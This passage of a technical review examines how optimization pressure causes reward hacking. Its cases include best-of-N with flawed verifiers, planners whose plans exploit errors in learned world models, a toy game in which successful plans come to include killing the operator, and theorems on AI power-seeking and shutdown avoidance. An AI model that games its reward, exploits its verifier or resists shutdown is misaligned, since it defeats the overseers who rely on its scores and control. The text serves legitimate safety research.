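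Softer selection can also recover some of the loss. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) made a proxy that matched the true reward except among the top few percent of answers, where they reversed the relationship. With the top 5% reversed and about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-N at the best temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. Their algorithm sets that temperature by finding where the covariance between proxy and true reward reaches zero. The algorithm needs a sample of true rewards, so it can't help designers who have only the proxy.

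If a proxy has alternating good and bad ranges, the average true reward under best-of-N can change direction several times as N grows, so a designer who finds one peak may have missed a better one. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the average changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. The claim holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

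### Image generators

Developers often steer image generators towards a learned reward r, such as a prediction of which picture people will prefer. One method changes the generator to maximize the reward directly. Another aims for the reward-weighted distribution, which is the Boltzmann distribution with energy −r and λ = 1/T. Drug and protein designers use the same kind of guidance for molecules.

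*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) describes methods that only maximize reward as highly prone to overoptimization, often losing quality and diversity. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) states that unregularized fine-tuning can produce unrealistic images with high rewards. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, but many versions need either an extra network that is unstable to train or noisy gradient estimates.

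A sampler that aims for the reward-weighted distribution may not reach it. At each stage of generation, exact guidance needs the average of exp(λr) over the finished images that the current noisy image could become. Most programs estimate this average from a few guesses at the finished image, sometimes only one. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) works out the consequences for normal distributions. The table applies its formulas to a generator whose outputs are standard normal, with reward −(x − 3)² and λ = 1.

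| Method | Average output | Variance | KL divergence from the generator (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact reward-weighted sampling | 2 | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| Guidance from one guess | 3.23 | 0.14 | 5.8 |
| Direct maximization | 3 | 0 | Infinite |

Guidance from one guess overshoots even the point of highest reward and produces more than twice the intended KL divergence. Making k guesses instead of one shifts the outputs by no more than a multiple of √(log k), so the benefit grows very slowly with k. Dandapanthula and Boffi instead reduce λ while the final image is still uncertain. This needs no extra computation, is exact for a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, and reduced the problem in tests on the text-to-image model FLUX.1.

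The same guidance can also select too weakly. Suppose the generator produces two separate groups of images equally often, and the reward is the same for every image within a group but lower in one group than in the other. Because the reward has no slope within either group, guidance leaves half the outputs in the worse group. Keeping the highest-reward image from every five runs puts 97% of the kept images in the better group.

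These results complicate the comparison between sampling and maximization because some failures that seem to come from the reward actually come from a sampler that runs colder than its stated temperature. In this example, the overshoot occurs even with a simple quadratic reward.

### Design by gradient ascent

Engineers who design molecules or DNA sequences often have a fixed set of past measurements and can't test new designs as they go. They train a network to predict quality and then change a design by gradient ascent on the prediction. To see the risk, suppose all the measured designs have a feature x near 0, and the network learns to predict quality as x, which is accurate in that range. The true quality is x − x²/4, and each gradient step raises x by 0.1.

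| Steps | Learned score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 4 | 0 |
| 80 | 8 | −8 |

Stopping at step 20 gives the best result, but this can't be determined from the learned score. *Design-Bench* (2022), a set of test problems for this kind of design, used a fixed number of steps and left to future work the problem of how to choose that number from past data. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) still lists the number of steps as a vital setting.

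Changing the score can make the number of steps less important. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) alternates between running 50 ascent steps from known designs and retraining the network so that it doesn't overrate the results. After training, the method runs a large number of steps, and it remained stable on all the tasks tried. Chen and colleagues similarly train Energy-Based Reasoners on the states that descent visits. But here nobody knows the true quality of the new designs, so the method has to score all of them conservatively, including any that are really better.

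### Planning with a learned world model

A planner that searches a learned world model can find actions that succeed only in the model. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied this by executing the current plan after every round of search. Its main planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), tries 300 action sequences per round, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30.

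On a task called Wall, where an agent must move between two rooms through a door, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. By round 30, the planner had lost 52% of the problems that it had solved at some earlier point. The same test on other combinations gave very different results, including these:

| World model | Task | Planner | Problems solved in some round | Share of those lost by the end |
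|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 52% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 14% |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 178 | 8% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0% |

Seven of the 13 combinations lost between 14% and 68%, and the other six lost at most 8%. On Wall, some of the position labels in DINO-WM's training data didn't match the images, and the bad plans depended on these mismatches. Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels raised the success rate to 82%.

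On Wall, the model's predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones barely better than chance. Limiting actions to the range seen in training raised success on Wall to 52% but lowered it on two other tasks.

A better repair used a small network that takes two consecutive predicted states and infers the total of the actions taken between them. The planner then penalized plans whose actions didn't match that total. With this penalty, success on Wall reached 76% after all 30 rounds, higher than ordinary CEM achieved at any point. This is good evidence for improving the energy instead of limiting the search, but the repair depended on a consistency check that many other tasks don't have.

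Gradient-based planners have a similar problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that optimized actions lead the model into states that were rare in training, where small errors build up over the plan. It corrects the planned trajectories and trains the model on them. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) instead blocks gradients through the model's state inputs, so that the optimizer can't exploit errors in how predictions respond to small changes of state.

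In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) put known errors into the verifier. A robot policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time, and a physics simulator scored each one for safety and progress. The researchers either added noise to predicted object positions or made the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. A task counted as safely completed if the robot finished it without breaking any safety rule.

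| Setting | Number of candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 tasks, flawed verifiers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| All 60 tasks, perfect verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| Avoiding obstacles, arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

On average, more candidates still helped a little, even with a flawed verifier. The experimenters chose the last two rows because they showed large declines, and each figure comes from only 10 to 50 episodes. Those rows therefore show that more candidates can make results worse, but not how often this happens. The obstacle group also partly recovered at 75 candidates.

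The safety errors followed a clearer pattern. When the program considered only actions that the noisy verifier predicted to be safe, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. With more candidates, the program was more likely to find an unsafe action that looked both safe and effective. Softer selection helped when the simulated arm was inaccurate. When it was too responsive, the best temperature raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. The improvement was smaller with noisy positions, and no single temperature was best for every error.

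### Translation models and the empty sentence

Machine translation gave an early example of better search producing worse output. A neural translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation, so a translation's energy is its negative log-probability. Programs usually look for the most probable translation with beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only a fixed number of partial translations (the beam size).

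Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a slow but exact search for the most probable translation. Beam search missed this translation for more than half of the sentences. Missing it often gave a better result, because the most probable translation was frequently empty.

Sentence length helps explain this. If a good translation has 20 words and the model gives each a probability of 0.6, the sentence has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000. An empty translation with a probability of one in 1,000 is more probable than that sentence or any other good translation with the same probability. Sampling at T = 1 would return the empty translation only once in 1,000 attempts on average. The most probable output can therefore be very unlike a typical one, as in the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions.

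The decline also appears in ordinary beam search. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review, shows English–German quality peaking at a beam size of 10 and then falling as translations become too short. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) extended exact search from the single best translation to the top k to study how a model's size and training data affect the errors among its highest-scoring outputs. It argues that ordinary search hides large flaws in the models. If so, adding computation to the search would expose more of those flaws and make the translations less usable.

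### A stopping rule and its cost

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often optimizing a proxy reward harder eventually lowers the true reward. They used small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards, and varied the optimization pressure by changing the temperature at which the agent chose actions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. They then derived a rule for stopping optimization before the true reward declines.

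The paper explains the decline with geometry. Each policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with earlier actions counting more. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. Training moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction until it reaches a face, and then along that face. If the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is under 90 degrees, the first stretch increases the true reward, but moving along a face can reduce it.

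The rule needs an upper limit θ on that angle. Training should stop when

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin(θ) × steepest possible gain

If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy improves at less than half its steepest possible rate. This is the latest stopping point that guarantees no true reward within the allowed angle gets worse.

The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. That is a large loss, given that about four in five experiments would have shown no decline without the rule. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The guarantee no longer holds if the designers set θ too low, and estimating θ requires some way to measure the true reward or the accuracy of the proxy. The rule makes most sense where a decline would be very harmful.

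### When lower energy keeps helping

The case for optimizing hard is clearest when a program can check a task's answers exactly. On a robot task of placing a frying pan, safe completion reached 100% with a perfect verifier but stayed near zero when the predicted positions were noisy. A learned energy can come close to a perfect verifier if it was trained on known solutions, as in the Sudoku systems whose accuracy kept rising with more descent steps. Optimization can also help without exact checking. Karan and Du improved results on mathematics and programming by sharpening a language model's own probabilities.

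When nobody can check answers exactly, search is safer if it stays in the region covered by the examples or corrections used to train the energy. But leaving that region doesn't always cause failure. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran gradient ascent on a learned score for DNA sequences. The predicted quality kept rising and diverged from the more reliable evaluation used as ground truth, yet the resulting sequences still did well. The paper suggests that this may be due to the nature of these sequences or the way it split the data. A gap between the proxy and the ground truth therefore shows that the predictions are too optimistic, but not that the designs are getting worse.

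The tail of the error distribution matters more as selection gets stricter. A large error on one output in a million will rarely affect best-of-10, but it can dominate a gradient search that isn't limited to a few candidates. Light tails make hard optimization safer only if large errors aren't concentrated on poor outputs. Designers can't check this from the overall distribution of scores, which doesn't show which outputs have the errors.

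A small trial that measures true outcomes is more informative. Tian and colleagues suggest running a planner on about 50 problems, executing its plan after every round, and counting the problems it solves in one round but fails in a later one. Simulated robots can fail in such a trial without hurting anyone, but for some tasks even one real failure is unacceptable. A trial this small would also probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10,000 attempts.

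## Does gentle selection stay gentle when repeated?

Gentle selection can become extreme when repeated, because the probability ratios from successive rounds multiply. Systems repeat selection across the decisions of a long task, the rounds of a planner's search and successive rounds of training. The total optimization pressure can therefore be much greater than the temperature or cap at a single step indicates.

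### Twenty decisions in a row

Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions, using a quantilizer with q = 0.1 for each. No single action becomes more than 10 times as likely as under the reference distribution, but a sequence of 20 actions can become 10²⁰ times as likely. For example, a person who takes a risky option 10% of the time has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of taking it 20 times in a row. If that option always ranks best, the quantilizer takes it every time. The KL divergences for the 20 decisions add up to 46 nats.

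Whether this matters depends on how the harm arises. If each decision does its own hidden harm and doesn't affect the others, the expected total harm is still at most 10 times its value under the reference distribution. Taylor's original work on quantilizers covers this case. But a trading agent might cause a crash only if 20 trades in a row push a price the same way, and a cap on each trade gives almost no protection against that.

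Designers can restore the cap by selecting more weakly at each decision or by quantilizing whole plans. In the table, each decision adds an energy drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

| What the agent quantilizes | q | Average total energy | Largest ratio for a whole course of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decision | 0.1 | −35.1 | 10²⁰ |
| Each decision | 0.89 | −4.2 | 10 |
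| Whole plans | 0.1 | −7.8 | 10 |

With the same overall cap of 10, quantilizing whole plans improves the energy almost twice as much as quantilizing each decision. Most of the improvement in the first row came from the much looser overall cap.

### When a long task needs a tiny q

Quantilizing whole plans works only if a reasonable share of them succeed. *The murderous shortcut* shows what can happen when too few do, using a game in which an agent must place N Lego bricks in a row beside a human operator. At each step, the agent places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, or does nothing with probability just under 1/2. With probability 10⁻²⁰, it presses a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick. The model keeps only the plans that finish the tower, which makes it a quantilizer with q equal to the fraction of plans that succeed.

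In one version of the game, both kinds of brick work, so pressing the button is just one more way to fill a step, and it doesn't become likely until the tower has about 10²⁰ bricks. In the other version, the operator knocks the tower over if the agent places a wobbly brick. Killing the operator makes wobbly bricks usable for the rest of the game, so every extra brick roughly doubles the odds that a successful plan includes the killing. That probability is 0.005% with 50 bricks, 60% with 65 and 99.9% with 75.

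The quantilizer's guarantee still holds here, but it is useless. Only about one plan in 10⁴² finishes a tower of 75 bricks, so if the quantilizer samples only from those plans, the cap allows any plan to become 10⁴² times as likely. At q = 0.1, the killing would stay extremely rare, but the agent would almost never finish the tower.

The post finds similar results in several variants, including one where the agent can kill only on the first turn. It also notes that the model leaves out human oversight and the way training shapes an agent's goals, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about real systems. The difference between the two versions is more informative. An action that helps once gains little from selection, while one that widens every later choice gains more as the task gets longer.

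### Quantilal control

In *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018), the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy completed quantilal control, a method for sequential problems. It limits how much more often an agent visits each state of its environment than a reference policy does. This prevents the ratios between the two policies from multiplying unchecked over a sequence of actions.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent knows each state's reward and how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Let Z(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state s, with earlier time counting more, and let Z₀(s) be the same share under the reference policy. Each state may have a hidden penalty, which is never negative and averages at most 1 under the reference policy. The weight η sets how heavily the penalty counts against the reward.

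The agent assumes the worst penalty that fits these conditions. An adversary would put the whole penalty on the state whose visits had risen by the largest factor, so the agent's guaranteed result is

average reward − η × largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s)

Quantilal control picks the policy that maximizes this. Suppose the reference policy spends 90% of its time in an office, 9% in a workshop and 1% on a roof, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If the agent can divide its time freely and η is 0.05, the best division is 90% in the workshop and 10% on the roof. The largest ratio is then 10, and quantilizing with q = 0.1 gives the same division.

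The two methods differ when the agent can't divide its time freely. Suppose reaching the roof takes 20 particular actions in a row, and the reference policy takes each with probability 10%. Quantilizing each action at q = 0.1 could bring the agent to the roof every time. Under quantilal control, the penalty for going there every time would be 10²⁰ × η, so the agent would almost never go.

Ranking complete policies would be impractical, so Kosoy works with state visits instead. An exact solution can then be computed in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The solution may need to randomize, but its choice of action can depend on the current state alone.

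The guarantee covers only harms tied to individual states. If a harm comes from a combination of visits, such as 20 trades in the same direction, the state has to include a record of past trades, which can greatly increase the number of states. The basic method also requires a correct model of the environment. Kosoy did not cover agents that must learn the environment, leaving them for later work.

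### Cooling tokens or whole answers

Temperature raises a similar problem in language models, which write an answer one token at a time. Lowering the temperature of each token can favour different answers from lowering the temperature of the whole answer. Dai and Du illustrate this with two possible first tokens. Token A leads to one answer with a probability of 0.4, while token B leads to three answers with a probability of 0.2 each.

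At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares probabilities. If it squares the probabilities of whole answers, A gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B gets 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A is more likely. If it squares the probabilities of first tokens, A still gets 0.16 but B gets 0.6² = 0.36, so B is more likely. The table gives the probability of choosing A.

| Temperature | Applied to whole answers | Applied to each token |
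|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |

Cooling the tokens moves the sampler away from the most probable answer. If the energy is the negative log-probability of the whole answer, cooling each token to a temperature of 0.5 raises the average energy from 1.33 to 1.40. The earlier proof that cooling never raises the average energy applies only when the temperature acts on complete outputs.

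Sampling whole answers correctly one token at a time requires knowing how good every possible continuation of each token would be. Dai and Du describe approximations that use a learned estimate of this. One of them, sequential Monte Carlo, extends many partial answers in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping the others. With a final correction, its output approaches the intended distribution as the number of parallel answers grows. Karan and Du's whole-answer sampler, described earlier, rewrites parts of an answer instead.

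The two kinds of cooling give the same result when each token is chosen independently, but the pressure still builds up over a long text. Suppose each of 500 tokens has two options, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the likelier option rises to 98.8%, a small change for one token. But the probability of the text that uses the likelier option every time rises from about 10⁻²³ to 0.2%, an increase of about 10²⁰ times.

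### A reference distribution that moves

Pressure also builds up when a system selects from its own earlier output. One round of Boltzmann sampling multiplies p₀(x) by exp(−E(x)/T). If the next round uses the result as its reference distribution and applies the same energy, it multiplies by the same factor again. After n rounds the distribution is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(−nE(x)/T)

which is a Boltzmann distribution at temperature T/n. Ten rounds at T = 1 are therefore equivalent to one draw at T = 0.1. The strength of best-of-N and quantilizing grows even faster, because each round ranks the survivors of the round before. If ties never happen, the equivalents are:

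| Rule in each round | Equivalent after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann sampling at T = 1 | Boltzmann sampling at T = 0.1 |
| Best-of-2 | Best-of-1,024 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | Quantilizer, q = 0.001 |

Limiting the KL divergence of each round can hide how far the distribution moves in total. With standard normal energies, each round at T = 1 has a KL divergence of only 0.5 nats from the round before. After ten rounds these add up to 5 nats, but the divergence from the original distribution is 50 nats. The effect of errors in the energy also compounds. If the energy of a bad answer is 3 too low, the error multiplies its odds by about 20 after one round and about 10¹³ after ten. Retraining the energy between rounds can reduce this effect, provided the new energy doesn't repeat the same error.

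Many planners work this way. If the cross-entropy method described earlier keeps the best 10% of its action sequences in each round and fits the next distribution to them perfectly, 11 rounds are equivalent to quantilizing at q = 10⁻¹¹. Real fits are imperfect, but this compounding helps explain why Tian and colleagues saw some plans fail after more rounds of search.

Another planner, MPPI (model predictive path integral control), averages the sampled sequences with Boltzmann weights and centres the next round on the average. Dai and Du identify repeated rounds of either method as mirror descent, an optimization method in which each step stays close to the last result. In MPPI, the temperature T may control only how fast the plan approaches the minimum. For example, if the energy is x²/2 and each round samples many candidates around the current plan with variance 1, each round multiplies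 x by T/(T + 1). A plan that starts at x = 5 reaches 0.005 after ten rounds at T = 1. At T = 10 it reaches only 1.9 after ten rounds, but 0.04 after 50. The plan that the agent carries out converges on the minimum even though the candidates remain random.

Whether repeated training stays gentle depends on which model the KL penalty is measured from. A penalty measured from the original model keeps the same target at temperature T, no matter how many updates there are. If the penalty is measured from the previous version of the model, it limits each update but not the total change. Dai and Du classify two common reinforcement-learning methods, TRPO and PPO, as variants of this second approach, although developers often also add a penalty measured from the original model.

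The repeated form of BOND, a method that trains a model to imitate its own best-of-N output, also changes its reference model each round. Dai and Du describe an alternative, WIND, that keeps the original model as the reference. WIND scores an answer by the fraction of the trained model's own answers that the answer matches or beats. This score lies between 0 and 1, so an answer can become at most exp(1/T) times as likely as it was under the original model, which is 7.4 times at T = 0.5.

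### Search built into the weights

After training of this kind, you can't tell the total optimization pressure from the temperature used at run time. Dai and Du describe fine-tuning as a way to do the search once, during training, so that the model needs less search for each new input. Suppose a model has learned to imitate best-of-100 exactly. Drawing one answer from it at T = 1 adds no further selection, but some answers are already nearly 100 times as likely as they were under the original model. Running best-of-10 on the trained model is equivalent to running best-of-1,000 on the original.

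With repeated Boltzmann selection, the inverse temperatures add. If training has already brought a model to the Boltzmann distribution at T = 0.2, and the program then selects among its answers using the same energy function at T = 0.5, the total inverse temperature is 5 + 2 = 7. The effective temperature is therefore 1/7, or about 0.14.

Raising the ordinary sampling temperature doesn't undo the training either. Suppose the original model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and training at T = 1 uses an energy that is 3 lower for B. The trained model gives B 69% of the time. Sampling from it at a temperature of 2 lowers this to 60%, and no temperature, however high, lowers it below 50%. A higher temperature flattens all of the model's preferences, including the original preference for A.

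Designers who still have the original model can compare its probabilities with the trained model's and estimate the KL divergence. They can also reweight the trained model's answers to match a chosen target:

weight = original probability × exp(−E/T) / trained probability

This works if the trained model still gives some probability to every answer the target includes. A customer who receives only text from the trained model can't make either calculation.

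Testing single answers can also underestimate how strongly a system selects, because it misses pressure the system adds later. Dai and Du describe methods that train a model specifically for use with best-of-N. Such a model needs only one good answer among its N attempts, so its individual answers can stay varied and often mediocre.

### Does sampling make a system less like an agent?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a system that samples doesn't necessarily have less reason than a minimizer to avoid shutdown or gather resources, even if it pursues its goal less single-mindedly. In the paper, seeking power means moving to situations from which an agent could achieve a wide range of goals, mainly by staying active and keeping options open.

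Their condition is retargetability, meaning that changing the goal can redirect the choice. Let B be a set of outcomes that require keeping options open, and A a smaller set that doesn't. Rearranging a goal changes which outcomes get which scores. A decision procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if every goal that makes it favour A has n rearrangements that make it favour B, and no two goals that favour A share any of these n rearrangements. It follows that, among all the rearrangements of any goal, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

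Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A maximizer survives under four of them, because death gets the top score in only two. A Boltzmann sampler at T = 1 is also more likely to survive than die under four of the six. The same result holds for best-of-N, satisficers, quantilizers and even agents that minimize the score, provided they distinguish outcomes only by score.

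Retargetability also depends on what a system can learn to do. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring a temple full of traps, the older learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards can't send it anywhere else. An algorithm that can reach three more rooms can find the key in the first room or a sword in a later one. If it stays for the key, swapping the values of the two items makes it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, so any protection that comes from incompetence would be temporary.

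But the theorem counts goals without measuring how strongly each one affects the choice. The table gives a Boltzmann sampler's probability of surviving in the Pac-Man example at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Death scores 10 | Death scores 5 | Death scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| 10 | 49% | 69% | 81% |
| 100 | 65% | 67% | 68% |

At T = 100, the goal barely affects the choice, and survival is more likely than death under every goal only because two of the three outcomes involve survival. Averaged over the six assignments, the survival rate is exactly two in three at every temperature, the same as when picking an outcome at random. Calling all of these systems power-seeking hides a large difference between them.

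The results also depend on the assumption that the procedure treats outcomes alike. The quantilizer result requires a uniform reference distribution, and the Boltzmann version uses one too. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown or avoid it in two ways, and the reference distribution gives each way of avoiding it a probability of one in two million. Even if shutdown scores 0 and the alternatives score 5 and 10, a Boltzmann sampler at T = 1 avoids shutdown only 1.1% of the time. At T = 0.5, it avoids shutdown 99.6% of the time. A quantilizer at q = 0.01 avoids shutdown at most once in 10,000 attempts, whatever the scores are.

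Counting rearrangements is also little help in predicting which goals developers will give a system. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove that anyone will build power-seeking agents, and they exclude systems whose goals match human interests. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that randomly selected desires create some biases in a rational agent, including towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve its desires. But a bias across random desires doesn't by itself predict what a trained system will do.

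Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful to almost everyone, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad argues that an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues doesn't establish the third claim, and expects many of the same objections to apply to its extensions. This is a sound objection to inferring catastrophe from the theorems. Thorstad's evidence that advanced systems would respect other values is weaker, because part of it is GPT-4o's answers when asked what it would do.

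How strongly a sampler favors the power-gaining option matters most when gaining power takes many consistent choices. Suppose an agent faces the Pac-Man choice 100 times, with death always scoring 0, and must survive every time. A sampler at T = 1 succeeds 99.5% of the time, one at T = 10 about once in a billion attempts, and one at T = 100 almost never. A high temperature protects much less when one choice is enough, as with the button in the Lego game, because a single unlikely action can make every later step easier.
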